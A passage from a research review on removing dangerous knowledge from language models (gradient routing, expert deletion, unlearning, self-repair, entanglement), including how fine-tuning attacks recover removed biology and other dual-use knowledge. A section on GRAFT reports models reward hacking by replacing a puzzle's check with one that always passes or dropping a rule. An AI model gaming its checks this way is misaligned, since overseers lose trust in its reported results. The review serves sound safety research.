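GRAM matched filtering on every measure, while fine-tuning reversed nearly all of MaxEnt's effect. The ratios for removed topics are high because stories on different topics share most of their language. When a story opened with a boy hearing a whirring sound before dawn, the GRAM model continued it with a small glowing alien when it had its alien module, and with tiny robots in a field when it didn't.

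The next experiment used models with 800 million parameters and four dual-use subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp code, which stood in for specialized code. Each subject had about 40 million tokens, compared with 16 billion tokens of general text. The general text included ordinary scientific papers in the same format, so a model without the modules would not do badly merely because it had not been trained on any papers.

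GRAM again removed the subjects about as well as filtering and kept general performance close to that of an unfiltered model. MaxEnt seemed to remove them too, but fine-tuning mostly reversed the removal. In a few sentences examined closely, deleting a module mainly raised the loss on technical words, such as "latency" in a sentence about a virus, and hardly affected the surrounding words.

A simpler method did about as well. The researchers trained a model on general text only, then added one LoRA adapter for each subject. Like GRAM, this avoids a separate pretraining run for every combination of subjects. But when they switched on all four adapters at once, performance fell on every kind of text. GRAM's modules worked together without loss, even though the model had never trained with all of them on. When labels are complete, then, routing's advantage over LoRA is that modules for different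 subjects can be combined.

### When half the labels are missing

GRAM had a clearer advantage when labels were incomplete. In a test with 400-million-parameter models, the researchers hid the labels of half the training text. GRAM used all its modules on the unlabeled text and updated every part of the model, while filtering and the LoRA method treated that text as general. On removed subjects, where a lower compute ratio is better, GRAM scored 0.60 and the other two methods each scored 0.85. GRAM was slightly worse on general text, at 0.96 compared with 0.99 for filtering.

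This is the strongest evidence for using routing instead of a filter, but the losses differ by less than the ratios do. If loss is proportional to training steps raised to the power −0.05, the illustrative value used earlier for filtering, a ratio of 0.60 corresponds to a loss about 2.6% above the baseline's, and 0.85 to about 0.8% above. The researchers also had to shrink each module from 10% of the normal MLP width to 1.25% to get good results.

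Half the labels were hidden at random, which probably made the task easier than it would be with a real classifier, which tends to miss the same kinds of text consistently. If the classifier missed virology in informal forum posts, for example, the module would never train on labeled examples of it and might absorb much less of what such posts teach. The researchers list this as a question for future work.

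### Whether removal improves with size

The researchers tested seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and scaled the training data in proportion. At each size, they compared GRAM, filtering and the LoRA method with an unfiltered model. For all three methods, the compute ratio on removed subjects fell as model size increased, both before and after fine-tuning. The researchers conclude that capability removal improves with scale.

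The first problem with this conclusion is that each comparison, like those for the slowdown from filtering, uses an unfiltered baseline that also improves with size. According to the blog post for *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, the larger models are still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones in absolute terms.

The researchers' explanation of the trend also concerns the baseline. They suggest that a small model improves on nuclear physics text mostly by learning ordinary language, which it can learn equally well from general text, so filtering out the physics text does it little harm. A larger model has already learned ordinary language, so more of its further improvement comes from the physics itself, which a filtered model can't learn elsewhere. This explanation is plausible, though they call it speculation. If it is right, the gap would widen with model size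 even if the modules confined knowledge no better in larger models.

The second problem is that the fine-tuning test used about 0.5 million tokens from each removed subject at every model size. The smallest unfiltered model was trained on about 2.4 million tokens per subject, so the test gave the model without the module 22% of that amount. The largest was trained on about 250 million, so the test supplied 0.2%. When the fine-tuning data is a hundred times smaller relative to the original training data, the attack will naturally recover a smaller share of the removed knowledge.

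The researchers acknowledge this and say the attack represents a limited adversary. Anthropic's summary goes further and says that bypassing the protection became relatively more difficult and expensive as the models grew. The experiment didn't measure that, because the researchers never scaled up the attack until it succeeded. When Glarou and Jaggi did so for document filtering, the number of tokens needed stayed roughly constant as models grew.

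There is also less evidence at the largest sizes. The researchers trained three models of each kind at the smaller sizes, but only one of each at 2 billion and 5 billion parameters. The results cover only one combination, in which the models kept virology and lost the other three subjects. According to the blog post, larger models fall further behind on virology when it is removed, but the models in this sweep kept virology.

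One result at 5 billion parameters is an outlier: GRAM did much better on retained virology than the trend predicts. The researchers plot their guess at the correct value as a dotted line. They trace the jump to a change in how they combined small batches into one update. In a check at 200 million parameters, the same change raised GRAM's ratio on retained subjects from 0.75 to 1.11. At smaller sizes they had compensated for the lower ratio by showing the dual-use text three or four times as often, and they kept that setting at 5 billion. In the same check, the ratio on removed subjects barely moved, from 0.70 to 0.69, so the anomaly is not a strong reason to doubt the trend in removal.

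In the sweep, GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every model size. Confining knowledge to modules kept working as models grew a hundredfold, which matters more to a developer than the widening gap. Because GRAM behaves like filtering, it also shares filtering's limits, including entanglement.

The largest model in the sweep is also far smaller than a frontier model, and no one has yet turned a GRAM model into a chat assistant. Instruction tuning could spread knowledge from the modules into the general weights, or train the general weights to depend on the modules. In a post on the Alignment Forum, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, who developed GRAM, say they measured only how well the models predict text, not whether they could carry out a task. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any production model and is not sure it ever will.

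### Moving knowledge into removable experts

GRAM has to be in place before pretraining starts, so it can't help with models that already exist. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to move dangerous knowledge within three finished mixture-of-experts models, including Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B, using a method called REX.

1. Find the eight experts in each layer that dangerous text uses most often compared with general text. Copy them as new experts, and scale down the originals.
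2. Continue training. Dangerous text updates only the new experts, and general text updates only the old ones, with the new ones switched off. Extra loss terms teach the router to send dangerous text to the new experts.
3. Delete the new experts.
4. Apply a light version of RMU to what remains.

The table shows accuracy on WMDP's biology questions. Fine-tuning used 250 million tokens of ordinary instruction data, from which the researchers had removed the life-science parts.

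| Model | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| New experts deleted | 62.9% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
| RMU only | 41.6% | 33.3% | 48.5% |
| Deleted, then RMU | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
| RMU only, then fine-tuned | 78.8% | 81.0% | 71.5% |
| Deleted, RMU, then fine-tuned | 63.0% | 64.6% | 55.7% |
| Deleted, RMU, experts restored for fine-tuning, then deleted again | 42.8% | 55.0% | 41.3% |

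Deleting only the new experts left most of the knowledge in the model. The deletion had a specific effect, since removing the same number of random experts from Intern-S2 hardly changed its score. But much of the knowledge had stayed in the old experts or in parts that REX doesn't train, such as attention. Putting the new experts back into the cleaned Qwen model raised its score from 32.4% to 80.8%, so they do hold the knowledge. However, they had just been trained on text about it, so this doesn't show that the knowledge had moved out of the old experts.

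Jin and colleagues describe REX as the only method they tested that keeps knowledge removed through later fine-tuning. They base this on the last row, where the developer fine-tunes the full model and deletes the experts just before release. During fine-tuning, the new experts take up much of what the model relearns, so deleting them removes it again.

Someone who downloads the public model doesn't have those experts. The row above is the closest test of what that person could do. Scores there rose to between 56% and 65% without any life-science training data. That is about 16 points better than RMU alone, but the knowledge is far from removed. Training on biology papers would probably recover more of it.

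REX also removes some general ability. The cleaned Qwen model scored 77.2% on MMLU, down from 82.4%, with much of the loss in biology and health subjects. The results show that gradient routing can work with a learned router and in models much larger than GRAM's, but that it separates knowledge much less cleanly once pretraining has already spread that knowledge through the model.

### Routing bad behaviour in reinforcement learning

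The same idea can confine a behaviour instead of a subject. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times, and training makes attempts like the high-reward ones more likely. Some attempts earn a high reward by cheating, which researchers call reward hacking. A developer can use a monitor to penalize cheating, but this may teach the model to cheat in ways the monitor misses.

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, used the monitor to choose which weights each attempt updates, without changing the reward. Their method, GRAFT, adds two sets of neurons to a frozen model. Attempts that the monitor flags update only the first set, and all other attempts update both. For part of training, the researchers use only the second set, on tasks where cheating is impossible, so that the model learns to work without the first.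 They delete the first set after training.

Researchers tested GRAFT on Qwen3-8B with number puzzles, for which the model had to return both a solution and the code that checks it. The monitor detected cheating only when the model replaced the check with one that always passes. When training penalized this, the model stopped doing it but removed one of the puzzle's rules from the check in about 26% of attempts. With GRAFT, the model cheated often during training, but almost never after the researchers deleted the first set of neurons. Its solve rate was also about 16 percentage points higher than before training. When both sets of neurons learned from everything, the model still cheated about 22% of the time after the deletion.

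Replacing the check already earned the model its reward, so training put little pressure on it to find kinds of cheating that the monitor couldn't detect. Such cheating therefore hardly appeared in the training data, which is a different explanation from the one for missing labels in pretraining. In six simple tasks with a 135-million-parameter model, some undetected cheating did appear throughout training, and GRAFT still reduced it more than any other method. But without the extra training on the second set alone, performance on the intended task fell almost to zero in two of the six.

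The largest experiment used Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned on recorded attempts at programming tasks. Half of the attempts contained cheating, and only a fifth of those were labeled. When prompted to cheat, the GRAFT model did so in none of 99 test tasks, compared with about 30% for both the original model and one trained on perfectly filtered data. Without routing, the rate was about 80%. Ward and colleagues note that a model that won't cheat even when told to may be failing to follow instructions. Without that prompt, cheating rates were below about 5% for most methods, too low to tell them apart.

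Ward and colleagues trained only one model per method at this size, and the tasks differ from those used for the smaller models, so comparing the three experiments doesn't isolate the effect of model size. They also found little sign of the mechanism that Shilov and colleagues had reported in pretraining, where unlabeled Spanish text produced much stronger updates to the removable weights than English text did. In Ward and colleagues' simple tasks, the two sets of neurons did not clearly separate.

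## How redundancy, localization and entanglement change with size

Differences in how models store facts may explain several of the size effects described so far. If larger models kept more of the invented biographies after unlearning, they may have had more routes to each fact, and their facts may overlap less if they also lost less unrelated knowledge. Such an explanation holds only if the internal property changes with model size and affects how editing or unlearning turns out. Researchers have usually tested only one of these conditions at a time.

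### Redundancy and self-repair

Researchers can test for redundancy directly by disabling part of a model and checking whether other parts compensate, an effect called self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) did this in a 7-billion-parameter model of the Chinchilla family, using factual prompts from CounterFact. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output on a different prompt, then measured how much each remaining layer added to the logit (the score the model converts into a probability) of the model's top answer.

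In the examples, one later attention layer added much more to the top answer's logit than before, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Some late MLPs, which normally lower that logit, lowered it less. The model had been trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts during training, so it had not been trained to work with parts missing. The repair was incomplete, and the logit still fell on average.

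Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, disabled single attention heads on ordinary text and used this measure:

self-repair = change in the answer's logit − change in the head's direct contribution

If an attention head contributes 0.5 to a logit and disabling it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3, which is called self-repair. Self-repair has been found in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models of several sizes. It was partial, and it varied so much from one token to the next that a model sometimes did better without the head. The neurons that responded also differed between prompts.

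By one estimate, normalization accounts for perhaps 30% of self-repair. A model rescales its final hidden state to a standard size before computing the output. Removing an attention head whose output points in a similar direction to the rest of the state makes the state smaller, so the rescaling amplifies what remains. This part of self-repair is not evidence that the model has a backup for what the head did.

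Much of the remaining repair may not involve spare copies either. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the parts that seem to step in were already working against the disabled part. They varied the strength of an important signal instead of only switching it off, and found that the contribution of many later parts followed a straight line:

contribution = own + γλ

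λ is 1 for the normal signal, 0 for no signal and −1 for the opposite signal, and "own" is what the part contributes without the signal. A part with a negative γ is a counterweight. Suppose own is 0.2 and γ is −0.5. The part contributes −0.3 in the normal model and 0.2 when the signal is gone. A researcher who compared only these two runs would think the part had changed its behavior to compensate for the missing signal, although it followed the same rule in both.

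Ahmad and colleagues tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged statements true or false. One or two neurons in each model accounted for slightly more than half of the total effect. Of 81 later parts that these neurons could influence, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those were counterweights. That proportion may not hold elsewhere, because the researchers had chosen parts that write words related to truth or falsity. Normalization explained at most 4.5% of the response they checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate for attention heads.

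### Self-repair from 410 million to 12 billion parameters

The best evidence on size comes from *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026), which tested six Pythia models trained on the same text in the same order. In each prompt, Mary and John go to a store and John gives something to someone. The correct next word is "Mary", and the margin is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

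In each model, Gupta and colleagues disabled the attention heads that retrieve the right name until they had removed a contribution of about 0.8 logits, then measured how far the margin fell. In another run, they held the main backup heads at their normal output so that those heads could not respond to the damage.

| Model | Contribution removed | Fall in margin | Fall with backup heads held fixed |
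|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.35 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 |

A negative fall means the margin rose. The three smaller models repaired all the damage, while in the three larger ones 54% to 68% of it reached the output. Most of the change occurs between 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters.

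Part of the difference comes from heads that lower the logit of a name the model is already predicting. In the 410-million-parameter model, these heads normally reduce the margin by about 25%, so when the retrieved signal weakens, they can restore a lot of it by suppressing the name less. In the 12-billion-parameter model, they reduce it by only about 5%. Gupta and colleagues suspect that small models overshoot the answer in their middle layers and these heads correct it, whereas the two largest models approach the answer gradually without overshooting. The heads behave like the counterweights that Ahmad and colleagues describe.

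The larger models still have backup heads. Holding these heads fixed made the damage worse at every size. Most of the positive response was spread over 34 heads at 12 billion parameters, compared with one at 1 billion. The backup heads' combined effect is small, possibly because some move in opposite directions, but Gupta and colleagues have not tested this.

Rounding the retrieval heads' weights to four bits, instead of disabling the heads, let 55% of the damage reach the output at 410 million parameters and 91% at 12 billion, though the share did not rise steadily between those sizes. OPT, another model family, showed a similar overall rise. Removing half of all heads at random produced no steady trend.

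This result is limited evidence about stored facts, because the model copies the answer from the prompt in this task. The Pythia models were also all trained on the same number of tokens, so the largest had about 1/29 as many tokens per parameter as the smallest. Developers now train large models on far more text, which could change how those models spread a task across attention heads.

The result can be consistent with Krishnan and colleagues' finding that larger models kept more of the biographies, because self-repair differs from leftover knowledge. In self-repair, the model compensates for a missing part on a given prompt. Leftover knowledge can survive on a separate route even if nothing compensates on the original prompt. Hochman and colleagues' backup sets of layers, which they measured at only one model size, are closer to leftover knowledge.

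Self-repair should matter most for methods that delete weights, such as pruning. It should matter less for gradient ascent, which keeps changing the weights until the answer disappears and so can weaken a backup too. If the Pythia trend also holds for stored facts, deleting the right weights would suppress more of a fact in a larger model. These predictions are conjecture, since none of these studies measured self-repair and unlearning in the same models.

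### Whether the right location helps unlearning

Localization has been tested more directly, because many unlearning methods first search for the weights that hold a fact and then change only those. Hase and colleagues found that causal tracing was almost no help in choosing where to edit a particular fact. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2025 paper *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* reached the same conclusion about unlearning, that success does not depend on targeting the weights that localization methods select.

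Such a result could mean that the location doesn't matter, or that the methods found the wrong one. Nobody can tell which without knowing where the model actually stores the fact. Checking the results against a second localization method would show only whether the two methods agree.

LACUNA avoids this problem by choosing the location in advance. Boglioni and colleagues continued training two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, on ordinary text mixed with personal details of 1,200 invented people. They divided the people into six groups and assigned each group its own 5% of the weights, drawn at random from most of the model. Text about a person could update only the weights assigned to that person's group, while ordinary text updated all of them. Three groups then served as the forget set and three as the retain set.

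To score a method, they ranked every weight by how strongly unlearning had changed it and computed

AUC = P(a random weight from the forget groups ranks above a random weight from elsewhere)

A method that changes weights indiscriminately has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfectly targeted one has an AUC of 1. Boglioni and colleagues ranked the weights in several ways and used each method's best result. Of the ordinary methods, SimNPO was best at forgetting email addresses in the 1-billion-parameter model, but its AUC was only 0.515. AlphaEdit and MemFlex, which both select where to make changes, did no better. A method can therefore pass the usual tests while changing mostly the wrong weights.

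For comparison, they built an "oracle" that applies gradient difference only to the weights that hold the details. Its AUC of 0.915 is high by design, but it also roughly matched SimNPO at forgetting and damaged general ability less. They then fine-tuned the unlearned models on other people's details and asked about each forgotten person 200 times. The oracle leaked email addresses for the fewest people at both model sizes, while SimNPO did equally well on phone and driver's license numbers.

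This is good evidence that changing the right weights can make unlearning last longer, but the main comparison does not isolate the effect of location, because the oracle and SimNPO also use different losses. Running gradient difference on a random set of weights of the same size would separate the effect of location from that of the loss. LACUNA also cannot show how localized natural facts are, since its developers imposed the location. The two models come from different OLMo generations, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of size.

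*Storage Is Not Strategy* (Qian, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt that finding where a fact is stored is enough. The study inserted invented facts at known locations, and its localization score identified those locations with an AUC of 0.981. But acting at the fact's location gave the better result for only 17 of 36 facts, while adding LoRA matrices gave the better result for 35.

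The best weights to update also depended on the loss. For TOFU, Qian and colleagues chose equally large sets of weights for NPO and SimNPO by predicting the effect of each method's own update. The two sets shared only about a quarter of their weights, although the losses are closely related and the facts to be unlearned were the same.

These findings are compatible with LACUNA. Qian and colleagues mainly scored methods by how much a model forgot minus the damage elsewhere, while the advantage of LACUNA's oracle was clearest when the researchers tried to restore the knowledge. The weights that let a model forget with little damage elsewhere may not be the ones that make forgetting last. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) offers a related hypothesis about facts in ordinary models. It proposes changing the MLPs that look up a fact, rather than the later parts that turn it into an answer, because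 an attacker might find another way to extract knowledge that is still in the hidden states.

### Parts that move during training

Fine-tuning can also make correct findings about which parts of a model matter for a task out of date. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B on tasks such as arithmetic and sentiment classification, and repeatedly looked for the connections that mattered most to each task. Important connections involving attention changed a lot, even for a task on which the model already scored above 85%, while those involving MLPs changed much less.

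They then fine-tuned only the 800 parts of Mistral that had mattered most beforehand. This worked better than training the whole model, but not substantially better than training 800 random parts, so most of the benefit came from training fewer parts. Accuracy clearly improved when they instead chose the parts that mattered after an ordinary fine-tuning run, but a developer would have to complete that run first to identify them.

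Factual knowledge should be the best case for localization, because it depends mostly on MLPs. Chen and colleagues tested this by unlearning WMDP's biology questions, where guessing scores 25%. Accuracy fell to 26.4% after updating the located parts, 28.4% after updating random parts and 31.5% after updating the whole model. Accuracy on the retained task was 45.7%, 44.1% and 46.7%, respectively. Updating the located parts worked better than updating random ones on both measures, but only by about two points. The paper does not compare model sizes.

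### Facts that use scattered pathways

Localization may also differ between facts in the same model. *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* describes each fact by its circuit, the set of connections that matter most when the model answers a question about it. The researchers first unlearned a forget set several times to find facts that were consistently easy or hard to remove. They then scored every fact by how closely its circuit resembled those of the two groups:

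difficulty = (1 − similarity to easy) / ((1 − similarity to easy) + (1 − similarity to hard))

A fact with similarities of 0.8 to the easy circuit and 0.4 to the hard one scores 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6) = 0.25, which means it should be fairly easy to unlearn. On TOFU, forget sets chosen for high scores reduced the average success of four unlearning methods from 57.8 to 43.7 points. Sets chosen for low scores raised it from 57.8 to 61.1.

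Facts that were easy to unlearn repeatedly used a few connections, mostly between early and middle MLPs. Hard facts used a wider variety of connections, more of them close to the output. This fits the idea that scattered knowledge is harder to remove. However, the score isn't fully independent of unlearning, because finding the easy and hard examples required trial unlearning runs. The researchers also observed the circuits without changing them, so some other property of the hard facts could make them both scattered and hard to unlearn.

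If larger models spread their knowledge more widely, their facts should be harder to remove, but there is little evidence on this. In the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, Gupta and colleagues found that 98 of 384 attention heads retrieve names. In the 12-billion-parameter model, 389 of 1,440 do, which is also about a quarter. A larger model may therefore use many more components for a task without using a larger share of them.

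### Entanglement in six versions of one model

The most direct test of whether entanglement makes unlearning more damaging is *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, September 2026). Earlier studies had compared different forget sets or unlearning methods, either of which could affect the result in ways unrelated to entanglement. Wybitul and colleagues kept the forget set and method the same and changed the model.

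Wybitul and colleagues trained six models with 254 million parameters on the same English Wikipedia articles. They used Shilov and colleagues' selective gradient masking for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of each model's training. They did not delete the biology weights afterwards, because they wanted complete models that differed in how separate biology was from everything else.

To check the separation, they averaged each text's final hidden states into one vector and measured the distance between the biology vectors and those for other subjects. More masking gave more separation on all three distance measures, with the largest jump between 40% and 60% masking.

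Next, they applied three unlearning methods to every model and compared the damage to other subjects at the same amount of forgetting, a rise of 0.4 in the loss on biology. With a form of gradient ascent and with RMU, the most separated models had about a quarter as much damage as the model trained without masking. With the third method, which pushes the weights away from their starting values, the model trained without masking had only about 1.3 times as much damage as the most separated models, and the margins of error for different models overlapped.

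The model that used masking for 20% of training does not fit the pattern. With RMU, it did about as well as the well-separated models, although its biology knowledge was hardly more separate than in the model without masking. RMU also did very little damage to any of the models, so its fourfold difference is between small numbers.

The experiment shows that the way a model organizes its knowledge affects how much damage unlearning does, but it doesn't fully separate entanglement from localization. Selective gradient masking concentrates biology knowledge in a few weights, so the less entangled models probably also had more localized biology knowledge. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that their training may have changed other properties too. All six models are the same size, so the experiment doesn't show how the effect changes with scale.

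### The width argument

There is a mathematical reason to expect less entanglement in larger models. Take two random directions in n dimensions, each represented by a vector of length 1. The squared coordinates of such a vector add up to 1, so each averages 1/n. By symmetry, the same holds for the vector's component along any other direction. The overlap between the two vectors therefore averages zero, with a typical size of

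1/√n

GPT-2 XL's MLPs have 6,400 dimensions, which gives a typical overlap of 0.0125. At 64,000 dimensions it would be 0.004.

Width has a larger effect on many edits than these numbers suggest. If each of N edits disturbs an old fact by a random amount of this size, the disturbances partly cancel, and at width n their total is about √(N/n) times the size of one edit. After 10,000 edits, the total is 1.25 times the size of one edit at a width of 6,400 and 0.40 times at 64,000. In this idealized case, a model ten times as wide could take ten times as many edits before the disturbance reached the same level.

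For ROME, the link between overlap and damage follows from the formula for the edit. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, show that editing a fact with key kᵢ shifts the output for another key kⱼ by a fraction p of the intended change:

p = (kᵢᵀC⁻¹kⱼ) / (kᵢᵀC⁻¹kᵢ)

In the Space Needle example, p is 0.2 for the four subjects that share a key and 0.8 for the fifth, so the fifth received four times as much of the intended change.

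Hu and colleagues measured the overlap, p, between 128 facts from CounterFact in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models. The values tended to cluster more tightly around zero in larger models, as the width argument predicts. But Llama-2 models showed more overlap than some much smaller GPT-2 and Pythia models, so size was not the only influence.

The main statistic was kurtosis, which is high when a distribution has a sharp peak and long tails. Kurtosis does not change if every overlap doubles, so a rise in it alone would not show that the overlaps had shrunk. The plots of the first layer do show values moving closer to zero, but the tails may matter more for editing, because a few facts with very high overlap can be badly damaged even when most others are safe.

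The width argument can fail because real features are not random directions. Suppose all keys share a component that gives every pair an overlap of 0.05. Extra width reduces the random part of the overlap from about 0.0125 to 0.004, but the shared 0.05 remains. If 100 edits all push the output the same way, random overlaps of 0.0125 add up to about 0.125 times the effect of one edit, while the shared overlaps add up to 5 times that effect. ROME's matrix C compensates for directions that many keys have in common, but it can't separate two subjects whose keys are nearly the same.

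Hu and colleagues found a few pairs with very high overlap in models of every size. In GPT-J's first layer, the overlap p was 1.00 for Vladimir Mayakovsky and Vladimir Bukovsky, and also for Windows 8.1 and Mac OS X 10.1. They attribute this to related meanings, but the wording of the names explains it better. GPT-J's first MLP runs in parallel with attention, so it receives only the current token, and both names in each pair seem to end in the same token. Their keys would then be identical regardless of what the model stores about them.

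Ren and colleagues' measurements of Llama-3.1-8B are better evidence of correlated features. The model's hidden states vary so unevenly across directions that they use much less of its width than random directions would. A larger model may also store more facts. If the number of facts grows as fast as the width, each fact overlaps less with any other fact but overlaps with more of them, so the total interference with each fact stays about the same.

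### From size to outcome

If entanglement explains why larger models sometimes suffer less damage, its effect should be visible when models of different sizes are compared, but the evidence is mixed. Di Gennaro and colleagues found that larger Qwen2.5 models kept more utility after unlearning, which fits this explanation. But ROME lowered neighbourhood scores slightly more in GPT-J than in the smaller GPT-2 models. Neither study measured overlap, so the results can't confirm or rule out the explanation.

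The table separates what researchers have measured from what remains conjecture.

| Property | Change with size | Effect on editing or unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | Measured: less self-repair in larger Pythia models, on one copying task | Conjecture |
| Localization | No clear trend | Tested in models of up to 8 billion parameters, with mixed results |
| Entanglement | Measured: less overlap between most facts in larger models | Tested at 254 million parameters; for ROME, follows from the formula |

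Combining the two columns into one explanation assumes that an effect found at one size also holds at another. For entanglement, researchers could check this by repeating Wybitul and colleagues' experiment at several sizes. If entanglement explains the size effect, the same amount of forgetting should do about the same damage to a small model and a large one whose biology knowledge is equally separate from their other knowledge. If the larger model were still damaged less, some other property would have to explain the difference.
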